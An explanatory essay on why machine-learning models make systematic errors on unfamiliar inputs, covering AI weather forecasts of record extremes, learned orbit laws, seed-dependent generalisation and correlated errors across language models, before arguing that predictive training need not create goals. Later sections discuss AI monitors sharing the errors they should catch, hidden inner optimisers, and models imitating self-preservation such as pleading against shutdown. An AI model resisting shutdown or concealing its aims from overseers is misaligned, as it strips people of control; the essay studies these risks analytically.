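### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Record-breaking weather also gives models unfamiliar inputs, without anyone having to delete training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every case in 2018 and 2020 where the weather at some location broke the local 1979–2017 record for that month. The 2020 cases included 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. They compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, a physics-based model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

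The AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES across all the weather of 2020, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking weather at nearly every forecast length. The AI forecasts were too cool when heat records fell and too warm when cold records fell, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang, quoted in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, says the models behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling". The models also tended to miss the same events, perhaps because they were trained on the same data.

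These results resemble the pull toward familiar storms in FourCastNet, but a perfect forecast of the average would produce a similar pattern. AI models of this type train mostly on squared error, so they learn to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that, given today's weather, tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve with an average of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The best forecast under squared error is 38 °C, and its errors average to zero over all such days. If we count only the days that turned out hotter than 40 °C, the forecast was 3.1 degrees too low on average. For days hotter than 42 °C, it was 4.7 degrees too low. The forecast seems to get worse at the extremes, although nobody could have made a better one from the same information.

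Two replies, *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026), make this objection. HRES simulates one possible future instead of averaging over many, so its forecasts are more extreme, which helps when the weather breaks a record and hurts when it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection by repeating the comparison on cases where the forecast, not the weather, exceeded the record, and HRES still did better. That check avoids selecting cases by their outcome, but it still compares an average with a single simulated future.

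The objection doesn't apply in the same way to the FourCastNet experiment. All the networks were trained with the same loss and forecast the same storms, so selecting extreme storms affected them all. Only the training data differed, and the networks trained without strong storms did much worse.

Ensembles, which produce many possible forecasts from the same starting point, allow a fairer test of the records because they can give a record some probability even if their average forecast is well below it. Wessel and colleagues counted how many of the heat records of 2022 were hotter than every forecast in an ensemble. The share was 39–45% for the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead it forecast, and 9–17% and 11–21% for two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to 9–16%, so many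 of its misses probably came from forecasts that were too similar to one another. Even after this correction, the AI ensembles scored better on measures that also count false alarms.

Van Velthoven and colleagues compared how well four AI ensembles and the physics-based one forecast the heat, cold and wind records of 2022, using a score that penalises both missed records and false alarms. In forecasts made two days ahead, the AI ensembles' penalties were 18–34% lower than the physics-based ensemble's for heat and 34–41% lower for cold. For wind, three of them had penalties 16–19% lower, while the fourth, a small version of the GenCast model, had a penalty 29% higher.

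A model can score better overall without better forecasting the records that fall. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat came from cases where the physics-based ensemble gave too much probability to a record that didn't fall. On the most extreme heat, more than two local standard deviations beyond the old record, WeatherNext 2's full forecasts were 17.9% worse than the physics-based ensemble's by a standard measure. There were only 28 such cases, and several may have belonged to the same heatwave. Three of the four AI ensembles also mostly lost their advantage on heat records when measured against the European Centre's own analyses instead of ERA5, though they generally regained it for records broken by a wide margin.

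*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about single-valued forecasts. Zhang was also the first author of the original study. HRES tends to score better when only the extremes that occurred count, while the AI models generally score better when false alarms count too. The AI models lose points mainly by missing extremes, and HRES mainly by predicting extremes that don't happen. Most of the difference comes from how well the forecasts' values match the actual frequency and size of extremes, not from how well they distinguish dangerous situations from safe ones. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical correction method to all the models, and GraphCast then did better than HRES for every kind of record and forecast length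 the paper considered.

Newer models have overcome much of the failure on heat records. But a temperature that breaks a local record isn't always out-of-distribution. It may be common in another town, and a model trained on the whole world has examples of it. The heat results show that AI models can forecast beyond local records, but not that they could forecast weather unlike anything on Earth since 1979.

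AI weather models still have trouble predicting peak winds in cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) evaluated AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. They could compare FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, with the physics-based ensemble on 41 storms from 2025, and FGN predicted storm positions better for about 90% of them. Yet FGN and the latest version of GenCast both underestimated the strongest winds. Developers first trained these models on ERA5, which itself underestimates cyclone winds, and then on analyses with stronger winds, but the models' predicted intensities remain close to those in ERA5. The first training data appear to still influence the predictions strongly, even though the later data contained better examples.

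### A goal that fits the same errors

The AI models' bias toward familiar weather can look like a goal. A forecaster who wanted readers to buy less electricity, unlike the earlier one who sold power, would make hot days seem cooler and cold days seem warmer. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in the AI models' errors on record-breaking days. Nearly every one of those errors would reduce power purchases, and their direction would change with the season. By a simple count of errors that favour the outcome, the models would appear to be aiming for it.

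Other evidence is explained much better by the models' training than by a goal of reducing power sales. The AI models had only small average errors over all the weather of 2020, but a forecaster with that goal would have reason to distort its forecasts on ordinary hot days too, because there are far more of them. Changing the loss also removed much of the error. FGN trains on a score for whole ranges of outcomes instead of squared error, and Wessel and colleagues found that heat records occurred about 0.97 times as often as its probabilities implied. It would be odd for a goal of reducing power sales to disappear when developers changed the loss.

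In the cyclone experiment, removing strong storms from the training data made the forecasts of strong storms weaker. This is what we would expect if the training data cause the error. A hidden preference for calm weather would not by itself explain why the error depends on which storms the researchers removed.

This doesn't rule out a preference that affects only the rarest events. But such a preference is an extra assumption, because we can already predict the errors' direction, their rough size and what reduces them from the training data and the loss.

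### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

A model can also fail on familiar inputs when the task is new. Astronomers could predict the paths of planets before Isaac Newton explained them with a law of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned something equivalent to Newton's law.

A transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network used in language models, learned to predict each planet's next position from 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. Its R² on new solar systems was above 0.9999. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that predicts no movement.

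The researchers then gave the network a small amount of further training, called fine-tuning, to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law says that this force depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For the planets of our solar system, the network received the correct force at 1% of the points along the orbits and predicted it at the others. Many of the predicted forces had the wrong size or direction.

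In a larger test, the network trained on the size of the force in 9,000 simulated systems, each with two bodies. Vafa and colleagues tested it on other systems but gave it two correct values from each of those as well, and they chose test points that closely resembled the training examples. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers, to find out what law the predictions implied. They did this for five random samples of predictions. One sample gave:

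F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

Another gave:

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Neither formula makes physical sense, and none of the five samples gave Newton's law. A simple method that looked up the two most similar known cases, using the true masses, positions and velocities, recovered the correct law every time, so the examples contained enough information to solve the problem.

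Vafa and colleagues say the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all the predictions came from a single fine-tuned network, which computes one function of its inputs. If random samples of its outputs produce five unrelated formulas, the most likely explanation is that no short formula fits the function well and the search found a different poor fit each time. The predictions were still wrong, but the odd details of each formula may reflect the search more than the network.

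Another test supports the claim that the network had not organised its knowledge around Newton's quantities. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100 small datasets in which the answers were a simple function of the planets' true masses, positions and velocities. The network often gave similar answers for very different physical situations and different answers for similar ones. The errors came from shortcuts that worked for predicting positions but couldn't be expected to work for other tasks, and they didn't lean toward any typical force or familiar orbit.

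### Errors that keep the legal moves right

The same study found more orderly mistakes in Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs. The networks trained on lists of moves from 20 million games, without being shown the board. Afterward, a transformer's top choice for the next move was legal 99.9% of the time. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned networks to report which discs were on the board. These networks often got some discs wrong, but the board they reported frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one.

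The original training explains why. Two different positions can have the same legal moves, and a network trained only to predict moves can treat them as almost the same position without losing much accuracy. This training therefore does little to make the network distinguish such positions, which matters when researchers later ask about the discs. Vafa and colleagues measured how well networks distinguish positions, with higher scores being better. The transformer scored 0.625 for positions with different legal moves and 0.458 for positions with the same legal moves. The other four types of network showed the same pattern.

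These mistakes are systematic, but they serve no goal in the world. They preserve legal moves because the training sequences contained only legal moves. The network's answers about the board don't affect any game, and no player gains when it places a disc on the wrong square.

### Which physics failures have a remedy?

A transformer trained to predict sequences can learn a Newtonian model rather than a meaningless force law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) showed this by repeating the orbit problem with three simple assumptions built into the training: nearby positions should be treated alike, small errors should not grow out of control, and the recent past matters most. The original network's failure therefore partly reflects its design.

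The assumption about nearby positions seems especially relevant. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each one its own symbol, as if it were a word, so the network had to learn from examples that interval 3,000 lies next to interval 3,001. A person who had to learn arithmetic from 7,000 unrelated symbols would probably miss some simple laws too.

Vafa and colleagues also gave a smaller force problem to three general language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions in each of five solar systems, with the correct force at ten of them. They told the models that a planet was orbiting the sun, but not that the numbers to fill in were forces. Most of the answers were poor. Five solar systems are a small sample, and all three companies have released stronger models since, so the result is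 weak evidence about current models.

Video models face a similar problem when they have to continue a scene with moving objects. *Apple-π* (2026) tests whether generated video follows physical laws, and covers gravity, momentum and inertia (Newton's first law). Models generally did worse when a scene combined several laws than when it involved one. They were weak at carrying information from one stage of a scene to the next, such as the speed a ball gains as it falls before striking another ball. They also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones, although the laws were the same.

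A video model could produce such errors by copying a similar clip from its training data or by losing track of an object's speed, and researchers can't tell which from the overall scores. They would need to know which clips the model had trained on and compare its errors with the closest ones. Either cause would explain the failures without assuming that the model prefers a particular ending to the scene.

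### Fluent answers without knowledge

Language models can give answers in the expected form but with the wrong content. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) tests whether these steps still lead to good answers outside the training distribution. It trains language models from scratch in an artificial environment called DataAlchemy, which allows exact control over the training examples. It then changes the task, the length of the reasoning or the format of the question.

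Chain-of-thought reasoning became unreliable when models were tested outside their training distribution. One interpretation is that models produce steps that resemble those in their training data. If a model has learned the usual shape of a solution but not a rule that applies to the new problem, it can write a neat series of steps that leads to a wrong answer.

Training from scratch makes the cause of a failure easier to identify, but it limits what the experiment can show about large models. A commercial language model is trained on an enormous range of text, which may include the changes of format that make a model trained in DataAlchemy fail. The experiment can show that chain-of-thought is sometimes imitation, but not how often a large model today meets a problem that is new in the relevant way.

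A second experiment traces some fluent errors to fine-tuning data. Language models often invent facts, which researchers call hallucination. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) finds that a model's invented answers tend to resemble the answers in fine-tuning examples about things the model had not learned before fine-tuning.

Suppose developers fine-tune a model on questions about people's birthplaces. For famous people, the model can use what it learned in pre-training. It learned nothing about the obscure people, but the fine-tuning data still give a city as the correct answer, so the model can lower its loss by naming a plausible one. When a user later asks about another obscure person, it again names a plausible city. If the developers had instead given "I don't know" as the answer for people absent from its pre-training data, the model would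 have learned to say that.

This resembles the way image classifiers often approach the optimal constant solution, a default answer, on unfamiliar inputs. But a language model's default can come from only the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, rather than the average over all of them, because the model can learn to respond to unfamiliarity itself. Developers can therefore change its responses when it lacks knowledge without changing its answers to questions it can handle.

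A model that confidently invents an answer may be following the answers given to unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning, which is a simpler explanation than an attempt to appear knowledgeable. Changing those answers can make the same kind of model answer "I don't know" instead. Invented birthplaces would be better evidence of a goal if they favoured some outcome across unrelated questions, such as by repeatedly naming cities that a tourist company wanted to promote, and continued to do so after developers removed that pattern from the training answers.

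## Do the errors cancel out across training runs and models?

The AI weather models tended to miss the same record-breaking events, although different organisations had built them. If their errors had been unrelated, averaging the models' predictions could have removed most of the error. Averaging removes only the part of an error that differs between models. Some of that difference is due to chance, because two networks with the same design and data can still learn different rules.

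### Many rules fit the same data

A number called the random seed determines a network's random starting parameter values and the random order of its training examples. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on new examples from the training distribution. It returns one of them more or less arbitrarily, and they may behave very differently on other inputs.

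Take the earlier collection of photographs where every camel stands in a desert, and suppose that no other photograph contains sand. A very simple model scores each photograph for "camel":

score = w₁ × (camel shape) + w₂ × (sand)

Each feature is 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't. The right score is 1 for a camel and 0 for anything else, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit the photographs perfectly. Because the features always appear together, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them never changes. A run that starts with weights of 0.3 and −0.3 ends with 0.8 and 0.2, while one that starts with −0.1 and 0.1 ends with 0.4 and 0.6. Both are perfect on photographs like the ones in the collection, but the first run gives a camel on grass a score of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.4.

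If the starting weights favour neither feature, the average score for a camel on grass over many runs is 0.5, but the correct score is 1. The starting weights cause the variance between runs. The statistical bias of −0.5 comes from the photographs and the training method, which treat the two features alike. Averaging the scores from a thousand runs would remove nearly all the variance but none of the bias.

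D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the training data reward the wrong rule. For the latter, they cite a network that diagnosed skin lesions partly from surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink helped predict the diagnosis, so the most accurate predictor on such data has to use it, and every well-trained run should have the same defect. Runs of an underspecified procedure have different defects, which the researchers found in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records after changing only details like the random seed.

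### One language model, a hundred training runs

An earlier experiment shows how large the differences can be. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run started from the same pre-trained parameters, and only the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples changed. All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples from the same dataset, MNLI.

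The researchers then tested the runs on HANS, a dataset that exposes shortcuts such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. In the pairs below, the first sentence doesn't imply the second, and a coin flip would be right 50% of the time.

| Type of pair | Example | Worst run | Average | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | "The doctor visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctor" | 0% | 19% | 66% |
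| Extra phrase | "The tourist by the manager saw the artists" / "The artists saw the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passive | "The student was stopped by the doctor" / "The student stopped the doctor" | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The runs varied widely, but their errors did not cancel out, because every mistake on these pairs was of the same kind: predicting an implication where there is none. On average, the runs were right on only 19% of the swapped pairs, so a majority of them can have been right on at most about 38% of those pairs. A vote among all 100 runs would have failed on more than 60%.

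On passive pairs, the runs hardly differed. The two people appear in the same order in both sentences of these pairs, so perhaps even a run that had learned to use word order would get them wrong. The runs also shared many errors on MNLI, where they did well. All 100 gave the wrong answer on 526 of the 9,815 test examples, about a third of a typical run's mistakes. Some of those examples are arguably mislabeled.

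*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis in which the same 100 runs formed two groups. One group uses grammar, and the other treats a sentence roughly as an unordered bag of words. The parameters of the two groups lie in separate regions of low loss, so which rule a run learned seems to have depended on chance.

### Larger models

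BERT is small by current standards, and chance might matter less in larger models. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested this on two Qwen2.5 language models in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. In each of 80 runs per model, they replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then retrained the model on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. The runs of the smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, split into two clusters. One scored close to 0% because it never learned the answer format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The runs of the larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, all scored around 25% or higher. But they also split when the mixture contained fewer multiple-choice questions, so the model's larger size reduced the amount of data it needed without eliminating the effect of chance.

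Chance also affects full pre-training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied ten seeds for each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of language models. The models acquired certain skills suddenly and at random, when they learned the attention patterns those skills required.

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pre-trained 278 small transformers that differed only in their seeds. The training text gave geometric facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never their coordinates. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines connecting cities. Each fine-tuning example used only cities in the Americas or only cities outside them, and the final test mixed the two groups. The models' pre-training losses were within 5% of one another,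 and their median accuracy on familiar combinations was 89%. On mixed combinations, their best accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%.

Pre-training loss poorly predicted which models would succeed. Fifteen of the 278 models reached 30% or more on the mixed test, and only two of those were among the 27 with the lowest loss. Yang and Park also ran a smaller test on Pythia, in which models had to combine two facts they had learned separately. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across ten seeds of a 160-million-parameter model, and from 30% to 54% across ten seeds of a 410-million-parameter model.

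Other studies find that training runs are quite consistent. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared fifty Pythia runs and found very similar training behaviour, apart from some outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much the predicted probabilities for the next word differ between seeds. Late in training, runs of the larger models became more alike again, while runs of the smallest never did. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found that, in models with 3 billion parameters, the effect of a training method had the same sign in every category of task for all three seeds.

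These studies mostly measure performance on ordinary text and standard benchmarks, where McCoy's runs were also consistent. Fehlauer and colleagues found less agreement on rare words than on common ones, which fits the idea that chance matters most where there are few examples. None of these experiments used models with more than 3 billion parameters, so they can't show how much chance matters in today's largest models.

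### Different companies, same wrong answers

Models from different companies differ in much more than their seeds, so their errors might differ more too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with the published answers of hundreds of language models to multiple-choice questions. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

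| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected if models chose wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models agreed more if they came from the same company or had the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture.

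The last column assumes that models are equally likely to choose any of the wrong options, which is rarely true. If one wrong option is especially plausible, even unrelated models will tend to choose it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's agreement with how often other models choose the same wrong option on that question. This correction helps in judging whether two models are unusually similar, but not in combining their answers, because a wrong option that many models choose can win a vote whatever their reason for choosing it.

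Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy, since two good models will often agree simply because both are right:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If it is 40% and the observed agreement is 70%, the similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. This concerns the researchers because developers increasingly use one language model to check another, and a checker that makes the same mistake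 won't detect it.

### How much averaging removes

For numerical answers, we can calculate how much shared errors limit the benefit of averaging. Let s² be the variance of one model's errors over many questions, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two models. Each error then has a shared part with variance r × s² and an individual part with variance (1 − r) × s². Averaging n models leaves the shared part as it is and divides the variance of the individual part by n:

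variance of the average = s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

If the errors of ten models have a pairwise correlation of r = 0.6, averaging their predictions leaves 0.6 + 0.4/10 = 0.64, or 64%, of a single model's error variance. If the errors were uncorrelated, only 10% would remain.

| Correlation r | Variance left with 5 models | With 10 models | With 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 28% | 21% |
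| 0.6 | 68% | 64% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 84% | 82% | 80% |

This formula requires a correlation, and the 60% agreement on Helm isn't one. Kim and colleagues did measure a correlation in another test, where 20 language models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. For two typical models from different companies, the gaps between the models' ratings and human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters.

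These correlations probably overstate how much the models have in common. If an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecast will have been too low, and if a human rater has an odd opinion of a résumé, every model's rating will look wrong in the same way. But human forecasters face unlikely events too, and their errors are much less correlated, which suggests that such events don't fully explain the correlation between models.

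The formula also leaves out any bias that the models share across all the questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of unknown quantities. Ten of them had a nonzero average error. If the models' biases had been independent, averaging all 15 should have made the bias about 3.9 times smaller, but it didn't shrink at all. The correlation between models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 when the researchers limited the influence of extreme values. In contrast, repeated answers from a single model varied almost independently around that model's own average.

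Majority voting also fails to cancel errors that models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Averaging still reduces the part of the error that comes from chance. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined language models that differed only in their starting parameters or the order of their data, and either difference alone gave most of the benefit of combining models.

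### Why models make the same mistakes

Training data are one cause of shared errors. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) reported that two image classifiers with different designs, trained on the same photographs, generally had more errors in common than two with the same design, one trained on ordinary photographs and the other on artificially stylised ones. Missing data had a similar effect on FourCastNet, where all five runs trained without strong tropical storms underestimated the strength of Hurricane Lee.

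Networks also tend to learn some rules before others. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) describes simplicity bias as the tendency to learn only the simplest features that solve a task, even when more complex features would be more reliable. For *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), researchers built datasets where several features each predicted the right answer. In one dataset, a single cut separated the classes on the simplest feature, while the other features needed several cuts. Three types of network relied only on the simplest feature. Scrambling it reduced their accuracy to chance, and scrambling all the others made no difference. These datasets were artificial, and it is harder to say which feature is simplest in a real photograph or sentence.

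In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the term "shortcut learning" for learning a simple rule that works on the training data but may fail elsewhere. The word-overlap rule is an example. If one shortcut is much easier to learn than the alternatives, nearly every run will probably use it. If two rules are about equally easy, which one a run learns may depend on the seed. This would explain why McCoy's runs all failed on passives but varied so much on swapped subjects and objects.

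Far from the training data, different networks can share some errors but not others. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) describes generated images that people can't recognise but that a network confidently classifies. A second network with a different design gave the same label to between 17% and 21% of them. That is far more than chance with 1,000 labels to choose from, but the two networks still disagreed on most of the images.

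### Shared errors and goals

Models' errors are often biased in two statistical senses. They may not average to zero over a set of questions, and although some vary between training runs, many recur across seeds and even across models from different companies. Any argument that relies on errors being independent therefore needs other support.

Neither result shows whether the errors favour an outcome in the world. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined science problems on which four language models agreed on a wrong answer. One problem asked for an enthalpy of formation, a measure of the energy involved in making a compound. All four models gave 1,900 in kilojoules per mole, which is the usual unit in chemistry, but the answer key gave the same quantity as 11.44 kilojoules per gram. The models made the same error because they had learned the same convention. Models with a common goal might also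 give identical wrong answers, so the rate of agreement alone isn't enough to distinguish a shared convention from a shared goal.

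## Why would predictive training leave errors without a goal?

Networks can share wrong answers without sharing a goal, but their training might still give them one. The argument that predictive training doesn't do this has four steps:

1. The loss scores each prediction separately, so skewing a prediction to influence later events raises the loss and gains nothing in return.
2. Broad training data come from people and programs with conflicting aims, so a preference that a network applied everywhere would make many of its predictions worse.
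3. Far from the training data, training doesn't penalise a skewed prediction, but it doesn't create one either.
4. Bringing about an outcome usually takes many errors that all favour it, and unrelated errors rarely do.

The first three steps come mainly from porby's *FAQ*, which offers them as reasons and doesn't claim to prove them.

### Skewed predictions cost loss

Suppose that half of the documents with a certain opening continue with the word "rain" and the other half with "sun". A model that gives each word a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.693 nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is a natural one. If it gives "rain" 60% and "sun" 40%, its average loss is:

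−0.5 × ln(0.6) − 0.5 × ln(0.4) = 0.714 nats

The skew costs about 0.02 nats, so training pushes the model back toward 50%.

The skew might still lower the overall loss if it made later words easier to predict. Suppose the word after "rain" is always the same, while the word after "sun" is a coin flip. A model that wanted to predict well could try to steer the text toward "rain". In pre-training this would not help, because the model's next input is the word in the recorded document, whatever the model predicted. Half the documents still have "sun", and the average loss on the following word stays at 0.347 nats. The *FAQ* uses this kind of case to distinguish a network that wants to predict well from one that simply predicts well. The first would make a worse prediction now to get better ones later, and predictive training penalises doing so.

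A small change in the training would let a model lower its total loss by accepting a higher loss on the first word. Suppose developers still scored the first word against the records, but let the model's own choice of word determine what came next. Giving "rain" a 60% chance would then add 0.02 nats to the average loss on the first word, but reduce the average loss on the following word by about 0.07 nats, from 0.347 to 0.277. porby draws the same contrast with reinforcement learning, which trains a system on rewards for what it does. A reward for the number of correct predictions over a whole text would allow a model to gain by steering the text toward words that are easier to predict.

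A transformer reuses its internal calculations at earlier words when it predicts later ones, so later losses can train those calculations to be more useful for later predictions. But during pre-training the network doesn't reuse its earlier outputs, so skewing an output can't reduce later losses.

The penalty is weak when the skew is small. A model that gives "rain" 51% is penalized only 0.0002 nats, about a hundredth of the penalty at 60%, and training on a few examples may not correct the skew. This step therefore works best against large skews on common inputs.

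It also assumes that the loss gives equal weight to all outcomes. *The Scientist AI*, a paper by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues from Yoshua Bengio's AI safety non-profit LawZero, points out that a classifier has a preference if its training artificially gives one class double weight. With double weight on "rain", the best answer to a 50% question becomes 67%. A smoke detector with this very simple kind of preference would report too many fires, but it wouldn't change its reports to bring about any particular result.

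### Conflicting aims in the data

In antichess, a variant of chess, players win by losing all their pieces. porby imagines a predictor trained on the games of one chess player and one antichess player. If a preference for losing pieces affects its predictions in ordinary chess, those predictions get worse and training weakens the preference there. In antichess, the same preference improves the predictions and training strengthens it. The predictor ends up with a preference that depends on which game it is predicting.

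Separating the two games can greatly reduce a network's loss. Suppose that, in a certain type of position, the chess player gives away the queen 10% of the time and the antichess player does so 90% of the time. A network that makes the same prediction for both can do no better than predict 50%, which gives an average loss of 0.69 nats. Predicting 10% for chess and 90% for antichess lowers the average loss to 0.33 nats.

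porby then adds more sources to the training data: other games, players of every skill level, human writing, computer programs and records of physical experiments. Each addition leaves fewer preferences that every source shares. A table of chemical measurements, for example, doesn't favour either side in chess.

The argument therefore depends on how broad the data are. The *FAQ* grants that a network trained to predict one person perfectly would have goals, because it would reproduce that person's preferences. The case of a network trained on chess is less clear. If its training also covers other subjects, with ordinary or blank answers there, porby expects it to remain largely free of general preferences. If training doesn't constrain the network outside chess, such preferences could develop more easily, although porby still doesn't expect it to become obsessed with chess.

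Nearly everyone who appears in human writing wants to stay alive, so human writing is less varied than porby's ideal dataset. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) warn that language models may learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. porby accepts that a predictor of all humans might end up with a few values that everyone shares, and is comfortable with this because everyone would endorse those values. That argument is more reassuring about kindness than about self-preservation, because people who want to stay alive themselves don't necessarily want a machine to resist being switched off.

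A network makes an error when it predicts a wish to live in something that has none, for instance by continuing a computer's shutdown log with a plea for mercy. Such errors could recur on many unfamiliar inputs and appear to serve a goal. But each would favour the survival of a different character, so they wouldn't all serve the same goal.

### Where training has no influence

Neither penalty applies directly to inputs that training never covers. In a ReLU network, a unit that is off for every training example has no effect on the loss, so its incoming weights generally keep their random starting values, though some training methods also shrink all weights a little at each step. If a distant input switches the unit on, it adds an arbitrary amount to the output. That amount may happen to favour some outcome, but there is no reason for it to favour the same outcome on many inputs.

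Most of a network's output far from its training data probably comes from units that were active in training, so in that sense it isn't arbitrary. The age-estimating networks that seemed to mistake specks for wrinkles were extending a rule they had learned on ordinary faces. A language model's rules are more worrying because it has learned to predict text written by people who plan, bargain and lie, and an unfamiliar input might trigger some of the same patterns.

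porby expects something like this, with "islands" of agent-like behaviour around the edges of the training distribution, but sees no reason for the islands to share a goal. The exception would be an inner optimiser that controlled all of them while hiding its own aim, which porby considers very unlikely to develop in a predictor.

The straight lines, default answers and weakened storms described earlier fit this view, although none of the networks that produced them had been trained on text full of people with plans. porby says that small experiments can't prove that future models will lack goals, but that porby's view would change a great deal if one revealed a goal where the argument predicts none.

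### How many errors have to agree

Suppose an outcome requires 20 errors to each go a certain way, and each is equally likely to go either way. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 go that way is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

A shared cause changes this completely. Let c be the probability that a single cause pushes all 20 errors the right way, and suppose that they are otherwise independent:

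chance that all 20 agree = c + (1 − c)/2²⁰

If c is 1%, the chance is slightly over 1%, about 10,000 times higher than if the errors were independent. Adding more errors barely reduces this chance, because the same cause can push a thousand errors as easily as 20.

Networks' errors often have shared causes, as the correlations between the errors of different companies' models show. But a shared cause like the faulty thermometer can't produce the opposite errors in winter and summer that the goal of selling power required. The more a goal's required errors vary with circumstances, the less likely a simple cause is to produce them all.

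Some harms occur only if a network makes the same error every time, but the error need not serve a goal. Suppose a company uses a network to approve or block another AI's actions, and the network rates every action as safer than it is. It might approve every step of a harmful plan, even though its errors aren't aimed at advancing the plan. In such cases, showing that the errors have no goal does little to show that the system is safe.

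### The Scientist AI

LawZero's proposal for a system called Scientist AI contains a detailed mathematical version of the argument. The system's central part, the Predictor, would estimate the probability that a statement is true. Before training, another process would label the data to separate facts from claims. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of "the Sun revolves around the Earth", which is false, although it is true that Ptolemy wrote it. Training on the true statement would teach the Predictor what Ptolemy wrote without teaching it to repeat his mistake.

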